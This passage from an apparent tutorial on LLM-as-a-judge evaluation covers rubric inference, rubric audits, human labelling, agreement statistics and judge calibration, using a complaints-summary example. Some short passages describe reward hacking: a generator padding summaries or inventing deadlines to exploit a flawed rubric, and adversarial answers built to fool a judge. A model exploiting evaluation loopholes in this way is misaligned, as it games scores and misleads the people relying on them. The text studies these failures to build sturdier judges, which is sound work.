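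None of these methods can determine from the ten choices which rule the manager followed. Inverse Constitutional AI would give both rules a score of 10. The L1 penalty doesn't help if the two rules produce the same score differences in every pair, because the predictions and the penalty then depend only on the sum of the rules' weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 fit equally well. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives rules from one person's history and drops any that don't hold across it, but both rules hold throughout.

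Testing on new pairs may not help if the same models wrote the new summaries, because the longer ones may again be the ones that name the request, and both rules will pass. The team needs a pair that separates the two rules, such as a 30-word summary that names the refund and an 80-word summary that doesn't. It can make one by deleting the request from a long summary and adding some harmless detail.

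If the manager picks the short summary, length alone can't explain the choices unless that pick was a slip. Suppose the manager follows one of the two rules but departs from it one time in ten, and the team considers the rules equally likely at first. One choice of the short summary then makes the request rule nine times as likely as the length rule, and two make it 81 times as likely. The manager might still care about both length and the request, so the team should also show pairs in which both summaries name the request and only the length differs.

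Even when everyone agrees on the criteria, their choices may not determine the weights. If the manager prefers a summary that names the request but omits the deadline over one that does the reverse, the request must count for more than the deadline. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4 satisfy this, but so do 0.9 and 0.05. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) therefore looks for all the weights that fit a person's choices. Using at most four comparisons per person, it found weights that fit the choices of 78 of 80 evaluators. No fixed weighting of those criteria could reproduce the choices of the other two.

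Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules only correlate with people's choices and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Sun and colleagues' results show how much two equally accurate sets of criteria can differ. Their learned rules and the human-written rubrics almost tied on RubricBench, but led the same judge to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, with each right in about half of those cases. Independent errors would have produced disagreement on about 28%, so the two sets' mistakes had little in common. Some of the disagreement may be random variation in the judge's verdicts, but the examples suggest that the criteria differed too.

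In one pair, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned rules favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised statement itself. In another, a user wanted a short, polite email. The human rubric rewarded completeness and favoured a reply that raised topics the user hadn't asked for, while the learned rules correctly penalised those additions.

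A wrong rule that fits the old choices can fail badly when a team uses it to train a generator. If the rule is "prefer the longer summary", the generator can score well by adding words without ever mentioning the request.

### Auditing a recovered rubric

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from six methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric and its own, on four preference datasets. It evaluated the rubrics on more than their ability to reproduce choices. AutoRule extracts rules from a model's written reasoning about preference pairs, and CritiQ was designed to find criteria for data quality. Unlike the other methods, AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task, without using any choices.

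The audit covers four properties:

- Structure: three models check whether each criterion meets five requirements, such as measuring only one thing.
- Reliability: the main measure is how well different judges agree when they use the rubric, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Fit to preferences: this includes how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer people preferred, on pairs that played no part in deriving it.
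- Robustness: a model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The "fool rate" is the share of these that get at least 7 out of 10 from the judge and that another model confirms as violations.

| Rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Preferences predicted (%) | Fool rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
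| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2 | 50.2 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2 | 33.0 |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

No method was best on everything. Judges agreed fairly well when they used the rules from Inverse Constitutional AI, but attackers still fooled the judge on about half of their attempts, which can happen when judges all miss the same loophole.

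In the column for predicted preferences, the rubrics scored within four points of each other, even though they ranged from about three criteria to 26. AgentEval did as well as most of the others without seeing any choices. Auto-Rubric scored highest, even though a typical criterion applied to only 3% of prompts on the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this. With 20 criteria, that is fewer than one per prompt. The judge must often have relied on its own standards, so a high score is poor evidence that a rubric contains the reasons behind people's choices.

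One of the two repairs in *PReMISE* removes criteria that distinguish the answers in many pairs but don't consistently favour the preferred one. Length was typical, as the longer answer was preferred only about half the time. This repair raised the share of preferences predicted from 65.0% to 68.6%. It would not remove the length rule from the manager's ten pairs, because the longer summary was preferred in all of them.

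The other repair rewrites criteria that attackers can exploit. Roy and colleagues give the example of a judge that rewards a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30. At the complaints desk, a summary could exploit the criterion "gives any deadline that staff have promised" by making up a date. The repaired criterion might add "score no more than 3 if the date is not in the thread". Edits like this reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. These rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model reported.

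The two improvements came from different versions of the rubric. The version that was harder to fool predicted only 64.9% of preferences, while the version that predicted 68.6% had a fool rate of 43.2%. A team that only wants to compare finished summaries might choose the more predictive version. If it plans to train a generator on the scores, it has more reason to choose the one that is harder to fool, because training will reward the generator for exploiting any loophole it finds.

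## Collecting labels that a judge can learn from

Even a good rubric leaves room for interpretation. For example, the criterion "States what the customer is asking for now" doesn't specify whether "wants this sorted" counts as a request. The complaints team therefore needs people to label real summaries using the rubric. It can then use some of the labels to build a judge and the rest to test it.

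### What a label records

Suppose a summary gives the deadline staff promised but leaves out the customer's request for a refund. The duty manager could label it in four ways.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each criterion | Request: fail. Deadline: pass | Identifies the fault | Treats a near miss like a complete miss |
| Ordinal level | Helpfulness: 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Records degrees of quality | Needs a description of every level |
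| Pairwise choice | Worse than summary B | Needs no criteria and picks up small differences | Doesn't show whether either summary is good enough |
| Written reason | "Doesn't mention the refund" | Explains the judgment | Takes time to write and is hard to count |

In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners at IBM wrote criteria for a judge on three tasks: summarising articles, drafting an office party invitation and answering questions about company policy. They did each task once with pairwise comparison and once with pointwise grading, which the study calls direct assessment, and ran 131 evaluations in total. Seven preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and the other four wanted to combine them or said it depended on the task.

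Participants who preferred direct assessment liked having more control, and one pointed out that a ranking still has a winner when every output is bad. Those who preferred pairwise comparison found it easier to write one sentence than a whole rubric, especially for summaries, whose quality is hard to break down. These preferences are only weak evidence about labelling, because the participants were refining instructions for a judge, not grading hundreds of outputs. They also rated the judge's explanations as more helpful with direct assessment, but the interface made the explanations easier to find in that mode.

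For the complaints desk, pass/fail labels on each criterion are the best default, with a one-line reason for each fail. Pairwise choices are worth adding when two summaries pass every criterion and the manager still prefers one. They take more work as the number of versions grows, though, since comparing every pair among five summaries of a thread takes ten choices, while grading each summary takes five.

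### Who labels, and how they read

The labels should come from people who will use the summaries. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where researchers define the population before they recruit anyone. If six duty managers share the desk and only one labels the summaries, the judge will learn that person's standard. This is fine if the company wants that person to set the standard, but the team should decide it deliberately.

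Even qualified raters can skim the answers they compare. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. Three raters compared each pair. They often skipped the later parts of the answers and went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases. Raters who reread an answer tended to agree more with the others, but agreement was lower when reading took longer, perhaps because those pairs were harder.

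The prompt and both answers together averaged 356 words, and a forty-message complaint thread could be several times longer. A manager who doesn't return to the thread could easily pass a fluent summary that says "no refund". To reduce this risk, the manager can first read the thread and write down the customer's current request, then label all the summaries of that thread against the note.

The team should also ban raters from using language models, because otherwise some of the "human" labels may come from a model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of human choices, but let raters search the web to check facts.

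### What the guideline says

People can read the same criterion in incompatible ways. In a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants had to define an "inclusive" party invitation. Some wanted it to mention every winter holiday, others wanted it to mention none, and one required the gift budget to stay under $40.

A guideline prevents some of this by giving examples of a pass, a fail and the borderline cases. For "states what the customer is asking for now", it might include these rules:

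- "Wants a refund for the double charge" passes.
- "Is unhappy about the double charge" fails, because it describes the problem and not the request.
- If the customer wants both a refund and an engineer, the summary must mention both.

The guideline for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset also from NVIDIA, describes every level of its scales. A helpfulness score of 2, for example, means a response is partly helpful but misses the user's overall goal. Raters also tick boxes such as "Key information is missing" to record a reason without writing a sentence.

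Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept clarifying this guideline during collection, for instance by settling whether a rater judging coherence should consider earlier turns of the conversation. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. But they also removed unreliable raters and kept only the labels that agreed most, so the increase wasn't due to the clearer guideline alone.

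Many researchers don't publish their labelling guidelines. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers released guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported training the raters for 18.7%. Some of the other raters probably received training, but a reader can't tell what standard they applied.

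### How many people label each summary

With a budget of 600 labels, the team could label 600 summaries once or 200 summaries three times. There is evidence for both approaches. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were often too few to compare two models reliably. In its simulations, spending a fixed budget on fewer items, with as many as 100 responses each, could give more reproducible results.

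The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they have different goals. Homan and colleagues fitted their simulations to ratings of qualities such as toxicity, and assumed that each item has a range of opinions rather than a single right answer. Estimating that range takes many people. Whether a summary states the customer's request is much closer to a question of fact, so a few labels are usually enough.

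The number of labels each item needs also depends on what the labels are for. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite earlier work that favoured more items with one label each. A single wrong label has little effect among thousands of training examples, but in a small test set it can make a correct judge look wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech, accordingly had three people label each of its 950 test items and one person label each of the other 3,800.

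A pilot can help to set the number. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses a rule based on ρ, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item. The number of raters *k* needed for their average to reach a reliability of 0.75 is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{3(1-\rho)}{\rho} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A correlation of 0.5 calls for three raters, and a correlation of 0.2 calls for twelve. Adding raters doesn't remove the need for enough summaries, though. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing judges, requires more items when labels are binary or when few people label each item.

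The team can also collect extra labels only where raters disagree. Wang and colleagues started with three raters for each HelpSteer2 response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 raters per response.

### Keeping each thread on one side

Suppose the team has four summaries of each of 300 threads and randomly holds out a third of the summaries for testing. About 96% of the held-out summaries would then share a thread with at least one summary in the building set. If the judge had learned from one of those examples that the customer wants a refund, it could use that fact to grade the held-out summary, which would inflate its test score.

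The team should therefore split the data by thread, with 200 threads for building and 100 for testing. All summaries of a thread, and all their labels, should go in the same set. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) likewise kept all four raters' labels for each item together, with 250 items in the training set and 250 others in the test set. If a customer opened a second thread about the same fault, it should go in the same set as the first. Any threads the manager read while writing the criteria belong in the building set.

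### Measuring agreement

Two managers should independently label the same batch of summaries from the building threads before the rest are labelled. Suppose they grade 100 summaries, each of a different thread, on "states what the customer is asking for now".

| | Second manager: pass | Second manager: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First manager: fail | 6 | 14 | 20 |
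| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

They agree on 84 summaries, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.84. But two people who pass most summaries will often agree by luck. If the managers gave out their passes and fails at random, both would pass a summary with probability 0.80 × 0.76 and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.24. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is therefore 0.608 + 0.048, or 0.656. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

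$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.656}{1 - 0.656} \approx 0.53$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with *D*ₑ, the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from everyone's labels together:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The managers disagree on 16% of the summaries. Their 200 labels include 156 passes and 44 fails, and two labels drawn at random from these would differ 34.5% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.345, or about 0.54. This is almost the same as kappa, but alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing labels, such as when six managers each label a different part of the batch.

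For ordinal levels, both measures can count large disagreements more heavily. With squared distances, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues used kappa with squared distances for HelpSteer2.

Both measures can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two managers both pass the same 96 of 100 summaries on "mentions any threat to contact the regulator", and each fails two that the other passes. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is −0.02. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a negative alpha when they labelled whether papers reported their raters' country of origin, because so few papers did. For a rare fault, the team should add threads where the fault could occur and always look at the raw counts.

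### What to do with a kappa of 0.53

The first thing to check is where the managers disagree. They have similar pass rates, and chance could easily produce the 10 to 6 split in their disagreements, so there is no good evidence that one manager is stricter. The larger concern is that, of the 30 summaries that at least one manager failed, both failed only 14. A judge built from these labels would get conflicting examples of the fault it most needs to catch.

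The managers should read the 16 disputed summaries together and explain their labels. Suppose that in nine of them, the customer wants two things and the summary mentions only one. The guideline didn't cover this, so the team adds a rule and both managers apply it to the whole batch again. In four others, one manager missed a sentence in the thread, so they correct the label. The last three summaries mention that the customer "wants compensation" but not how much. One manager finds this good enough, but the other needs the amount to approve a refund.

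Both managers should then label summaries of new threads. They have already discussed the first 100 summaries, so a higher kappa on those would show little. The new batch should also have about 100 summaries, because even at that size a kappa of 0.53 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. If the managers still disagree about the same thing, the team may need to split or reword the criterion.

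When two annotators can't discuss every disagreement, a third person can label the disputed item and the majority label is used. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a contest on judging how similar stories are, collected two labels for each of 1,237 items and a third for 208 of the 406 on which the first two disagreed. Its organisers estimate that the resulting labels are 89% accurate, so a majority label can still be wrong.

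A majority vote makes sense for slips, but it can't settle the three disputes about compensation, because a third manager's vote would only show which view happened to have more supporters among three people. The head of the desk could choose one rule for everyone, or the team could keep both labels and tailor each manager's summaries to that manager's preference.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

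Wang and colleagues largely treated disagreement in HelpSteer2 as noise. Their early experiments suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training, because inconsistent scores could confuse a model about what deserves a high score. They and their contractor discarded about half of the labels. A reward model trained on the roughly 10,000 remaining pairs scored 88.8% on a benchmark of preferences, while the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF scored 73.9%. The datasets differ in many other ways, including the quality of their responses, so this result supports careful labelling in general more than it supports removing disagreement.

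Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual HelpSteer2 labels, including those for pairs left out of the published dataset. Raters preferred opposite responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of pairs in another dataset, MultiPref. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more causes of disagreement for each. In the HelpSteer2 sample, 44% involved the amount of detail, 32% the format, 24% errors in a response and 22% an ambiguous prompt. They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste or unclear tasks, not careless rating.

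They inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters. Two responses can differ in length without length being the reason for a disagreement, so the share of disagreements attributed to taste may be too high. Chen and colleagues instead trained a classifier to identify which of four people had labelled and explained a set of sentence pairs. It was right 57% of the time from one label and explanation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. These raters' differences were therefore partly stable habits. But a stable habit isn't necessarily a legitimate standard, since someone who misreads the guideline will make the same mistake every time.

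Xu and colleagues go further and argue that datasets should preserve differences in people's values for their own sake. They accept that errors are a different matter and that it is hard to tell errors from differences in values. Where an institution needs one decision, they point to courts, which issue a binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions.

Filtering labels by agreement can hide disagreement among annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps only the three labels that agree most. Suppose five people compare two summaries on its scale, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and choose 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2. The dataset would keep 2, 2 and 1 and record a clear preference for the second summary, although two of the five people preferred the first. The dataset's agreement is high, with a kappa of 0.89, partly because of this rule.

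How to handle disagreement between labelers depends on the criterion. Whether staff promised a deadline is a fact about the thread, so disagreement about it is nearly always a mistake or a gap in the guideline, while how much detail a manager wants is a preference. The retest described earlier, in which people unknowingly label some summaries twice, also helps show how much of the disagreement is noise. Most of it is noise if managers disagree with their own earlier labels about as often as with each other.

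Measuring the full range of opinion takes many raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of rater polarisation kept improving noticeably up to about 20 raters per item, far more than the complaints desk has. But storing each person's label separately takes almost no extra effort, and it keeps information that can't be recovered from a majority label. The team can still calculate the majority later.

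### A dataset with human labels

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Language models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote 5.9%. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them use the scale consistently.

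Some of the five scores per response can add little information. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so one score largely predicted the other. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 because the models rarely wrote anything incoherent. Even after filtering, agreement on coherence was only 0.43, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. A complaints team that found a similar pattern in its pilot could drop the criterion that nearly every summary passes and merge the two that are highly correlated.

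HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, switched to pairwise choices and has 40,476 pairs. Each rater chose one of six strengths of preference or marked both responses as invalid, then explained the choice in one or two sentences. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as software engineers for code.

### Labels written by a model

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built the Feedback Collection for *Prometheus*, an early open judge, without human labels on responses. They wrote 50 rubrics, each with one criterion and a description of five levels. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, it wrote five responses, one to match each score from 1 to 5, with feedback justifying the score. This produced 100,000 labelled responses, 20,000 at each score.

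Setting the score first and then writing a response to match it guarantees plenty of bad examples, which are scarce in real data. Prometheus, trained on such examples, gave scores that had a correlation of 0.897 with people's on 45 rubrics, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. But a response that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 2 may not contain the kinds of faults found in real outputs. A complaint summary written to be bad might leave out the refund, while a real one is more likely to include a request that the customer dropped last week.

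Model-written labels can be good when the criterion is factual. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit, Gemini-3.1-Pro agreed with individual people about as well as the people agreed with one another (alpha of 0.602 versus 0.585). A current model could probably label whether a summary includes a promised deadline, but it has less information for judging what this particular manager finds useful.

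A judge trained on a model's labels can also inherit that model's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained the same small model on a later dataset from the Prometheus team, once with labels and feedback from GPT-4 and once with those from the weaker GPT-3.5. On a standard benchmark, the judge trained with GPT-4's labels matched human choices 73.4% of the time, and the other judge 68.1%. But on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer, the judge trained with GPT-4's labels chose correctly only 25.3% of the time, and the other judge 31.4%.

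Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the bad answers misled the judge whichever model had taught it. Only the gap between the scores is evidence that the judge inherited its teacher's taste. The gap remained, at 24.7% against 32.0%, when Liu and colleagues trained only on pairs where both teachers had chosen the same answer, so the written feedback must carry some of the bias. In one example, GPT-4's feedback emphasised features typical of its own answers, such as extensive citations. These teachers are old models, and the effect may be larger or smaller with current ones.

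A related problem appears when the same model helps train both the judge and the generator. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour generators trained on data from the judge's own model or a closely related one. If the complaints team used the same model to write example summaries and to grade the results, the scores could rise even if the managers saw no improvement.

The team can still use a model to label part of the building set if managers check a sample of its labels, including some for summaries that the same model wrote. The managers have to label the held-out set themselves, because if the same model labelled it, any of the model's mistakes that the judge had learned would count as correct.

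## Building the judge and checking it against people

The complaints team now has labelled summaries and four criteria that code can't check. A summary should state what the customer is asking for now, give any deadline staff have promised, mention any threat to contact the regulator, and contain nothing the thread doesn't support. The team still needs a judge that applies these criteria the way the duty managers do, and evidence that it does.

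### Three ways to build it

| | Prompt with criteria | Prompt with labelled examples, one call per criterion | Model fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Thread, summary, description of the quality | Thread, summary, one criterion, a few labelled summaries | Thread, summary, criterion, description of each level |
| Output | A score, often from 1 to 5 | Pass, fail or "cannot assess", with a short reason | A score with feedback, or only a probability for each level |
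| Cost | One call per score | Number of criteria × number of judges, in calls | Thousands of labels and a training run, then very little per verdict |
| Typical failure | Scores bunch on one value, and one quality affects the score for another | The judge copies a superficial pattern from the examples | Accuracy drops on unfamiliar kinds of rubric |

G-Eval, from 2023, is a well-known example of the first method. As Paramasivam and Rajkumar explain in *RubriX* (2026), the model first turns a criterion into a list of evaluation steps, then follows them and fills in a score. Models that score from 1 to 5 often give the same number to most outputs, so G-Eval averages the possible scores *k*, weighting each by the probability *p*ₖ that the model assigns to it:

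$$\text{score} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 3, the summary gets 3.6. With GPT-4, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the experts' grades in *SummEval*. G-Eval's prompts have no obvious advantage with newer models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the prompts on five current judges, without the probability weighting. The judges' average scores correlated with the experts' grades about as well (0.506, on a different rank correlation) as when the judges were given the human graders' guideline instead (0.501).

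Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* uses the second method. It sends a separate request for each criterion, because a judge given all the criteria at once may pass a summary on the deadline criterion just because it is well written. The labelled examples include similar numbers of passes and fails, so that they don't bias the judge towards either verdict. With four criteria and three judges, each summary takes twelve requests.

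The examples help only a little. On 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot replies labelled by a model, removing the examples lowered two judges' agreement with the labels by 0.6 and 2.7 points but raised a third, weaker judge's by 2.1. Running Gemini-3-Flash several times and combining the verdicts added at most 1.1 points, and doing the same with GPT-5.4-nano made it worse. The choice of model mattered much more. With the same set-up, the three judges matched the labels 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% of the time. These were single runs, so the small differences may be chance, but a team should probably try several models before putting much time into the prompt.

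RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had reached 86.8% on the chemistry answers after training on labelled answers. Prometheus, the early open judge trained on GPT-4's labels, applied this third method to rubrics in general. It takes a rubric and a response and produces feedback and a score.

RubriX, by contrast, writes no text. Its encoder, a language model with eight billion parameters, turns the input (here the thread, summary and criterion) into a vector *a*, and each level description into a vector *b*ₖ. The probability of level *k* depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

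$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big(100\cos(a, b_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(100\cos(a, b_j)\big)}$$

The level vectors are the same for every summary, so the judge computes them once. After that, a verdict takes about 28 milliseconds, however long the rubric is. A prompted judge using the same base model took 32 milliseconds when each of five level descriptions had 10 tokens and 516 milliseconds when each had 3,000.

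Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained RubriX on 34,261 examples in under three hours on a single GPU. On new criteria from the same sources, it chose the right level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the prompted judge. But language models wrote most of the training examples, including 22,450 from Prometheus's training data. RubriX was less accurate than a commercial model called Jev on six of eight sets of human labels, trailing by 11.6 points on *SummEval*. It also processes each response separately from the level descriptions, which makes it a poor choice for rubrics that name a specific fact, such as "gives the deadline of Friday 6 March".

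Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe, reads a whole rubric at once and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without an explanation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared it with low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 criterion verdicts from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Jev was significantly more accurate in four of the 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five.

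Jev's verdicts cost about six cents in total and took 29 seconds. The other judges' verdicts cost roughly $2 to $20 and took between 14 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes. The complaints team could afford any of these judges for a thousand summaries, though its long threads would raise the cost. The team should start with a prompted judge, because it can change a criterion by editing a sentence and can read the reason for each verdict. Cost and speed matter more when a judge has to score millions of outputs during training.

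### Turning verdicts into a score

A judge that marks each criterion separately leaves the team to decide how the marks add up. *Autorubric* extends the weighted average from earlier in two ways, with penalties and with rules for criteria the judge can't assess. As before, *z*ⱼ is 1 for a criterion that is met and 0 otherwise, but a fault now has a negative weight *w*ⱼ, and only the positive weights go in the denominator:

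$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j}$$

*Autorubric* raises any result below 0 to 0. Suppose the weights are 3 for the request, 2 for the deadline, 2 for the regulator and −4 for an unsupported statement. A summary gives the request and the deadline, but the thread contains no threat, so the judge answers "cannot assess" on the regulator criterion. The summary scores 5/5 if the team skips that criterion and 5/7 if the team counts it as zero. Skipping is clearly right here, because the summary shouldn't lose marks for leaving out a threat that nobody made. Skipping would be wrong if the judge couldn't assess a criterion because the summary was too vague.

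If the summary also invents an engineer's visit, its score falls from 5/5 to 1/5. A penalty this large works almost like a pass/fail rule.

Requiring a summary to pass all four criteria can cause good summaries to fail, because the judge's mistakes add up. Suppose the judge correctly passes a good summary on each criterion 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, a good summary passes all four only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. The team should therefore test the final pass/fail decision as well as each criterion.

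### Testing on held-out labels

The team can use the building threads as often as it likes to choose a model, word the prompt and pick examples. The test then has four steps:

1. Fix the model, prompt and settings, and run the judge on the held-out summaries.
2. Compare its verdicts with the managers' labels for each criterion separately.
3. Put the managers' agreement with each other, on the same summaries, beside the judge's agreement with them.
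4. Read the disagreements and decide whether the judge, the label or the criterion is at fault.

If the team changes the judge because of what it reads in the last step, it needs new held-out labels for the next test.

Suppose the results, measured with Cohen's kappa, look like this:

| Criterion | Manager and manager | Judge and manager |
|---|---|---|
| States what the customer is asking for now | 0.72 | 0.68 |
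| Gives any deadline that staff have promised | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Contains nothing the thread doesn't support | 0.41 | 0.43 |

On the request, the judge is nearly as good as a second manager. On the deadline, the judge needs work, since the managers clearly agree about what counts. On unsupported statements, the managers disagree with each other, so they should settle the guideline before anyone changes the judge's prompt. An average over the three criteria would hide these differences. The table leaves out threats to contact the regulator, which are too rare for kappa to be useful.

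Knowing how often human raters agree with each other helps in interpreting a judge's agreement with them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison with decision models, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same level as the human label, out of five, on only 14.1% of verdicts about learners' essays. Human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time, so the main problem was the judge rather than the difficulty of the task. The judge was too harsh. Human raters put 36.3% of the essays' grades in the top two levels, while none of the three LLM judges put more than 4.2% there. Part of this gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human labels fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' rubric didn't mention.

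Comparing the judge with a trivial baseline is just as useful. On their sample of HelpSteer2, guessing without reading the reply was right 60.0% of the time, while the three LLM judges scored between 39.2% and 54.6%. On another set, of long answers to questions, a program that used only the answer's source (ChatGPT or a Reddit user) scored 68.1%, and no judge did significantly better. The complaints team could compare its judge with a program that passes every summary.

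Reading the judge's errors shows what to fix. On *Autorubric*'s chatbot replies, Gemini-3-Flash got 81% of the length labels right, but it caught only 14% of the replies that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short.

Han and Kim found a stranger error while testing a criterion that passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user a follow-up question. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of questions, its explanation correctly said the response should fail, but its verdict was a pass. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. A team that saw only the verdicts might conclude that the judge couldn't recognise a question. Rewording the criterion so that "yes" always means good would be a sensible first fix.

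### Correcting the pass rate

When the team runs the judge on new summaries, the pass rate is a biased estimate of the share that are good. Suppose the judge passes 72% of a new batch, and on the held-out labels it passed 95% of the good summaries but also 40% of the bad ones.

Let θ be the true share of good summaries. The passes consist of 95% of the good summaries and 40% of the bad:

$$0.72 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.40\,(1 - \theta)$$

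Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.72 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.32}{0.55} \approx 0.58$$

So about 58% of the summaries are good, not 72%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

The 0.55 in the denominator is also a measure of how much the judge shrinks differences. If a better prompt raised the true share of good summaries by 10 points, the judge's pass rate would rise by only 5.5 points. If a judge passed good and bad summaries equally often, the denominator would be zero, and the true share could not be recovered from the pass rate.

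The result is uncertain because the 95% and the 60% are estimates. Suppose they come from 100 summaries of different threads, 60 good and 40 bad, and the new batch has 1,000 summaries. The usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the true share could be from 44% to 72%. The margin grows to about 26 points if the test has 20 good and 10 bad summaries, and shrinks to about 8 points if it has 240 good and 160 bad.

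In the example with 100 labels, about 70% of the variance comes from the 40 bad summaries, so labelling more bad ones would help most, as long as the team doesn't use the judge's verdicts to find them. Doing that would distort the error rates.

If the 100 labelled summaries were a random sample of the same batch, the team could skip the correction. Sixty good summaries out of 100 gives a direct estimate of 60%, with a margin of about 10 points, and this estimate is better than the corrected figure. The correction is useful for later, unlabelled batches, where the share of good summaries may have changed.

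It then assumes the judge's error rates have stayed the same. A new generator might make subtler mistakes. If the judge passed 60% of the bad summaries instead of 40%, the same 72% pass rate would mean only 34% were good. So whenever the team changes the generator, it should ask the managers to label some of the new summaries, then use those labels to measure the judge's error rates again.

### When judges agree with each other

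Human labels are expensive, and agreement between several judges might seem like a good substitute. If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and clarifying it might make them more accurate. Han and Kim tested this idea with 129,770 requests to five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

They used the existing human labels for news summaries in *SummEval*, chat replies in *USR*, and medical conversations in HealthBench. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the *SummEval* and *USR* guidelines into short clauses, while HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were. The five judges applied each clause to a development set containing a fifth of the data. The editor rewrote the 23 clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed examples and the judges' reasons. It had no access to the human labels. As a control, it rewrote 23 other clauses in the same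 way.

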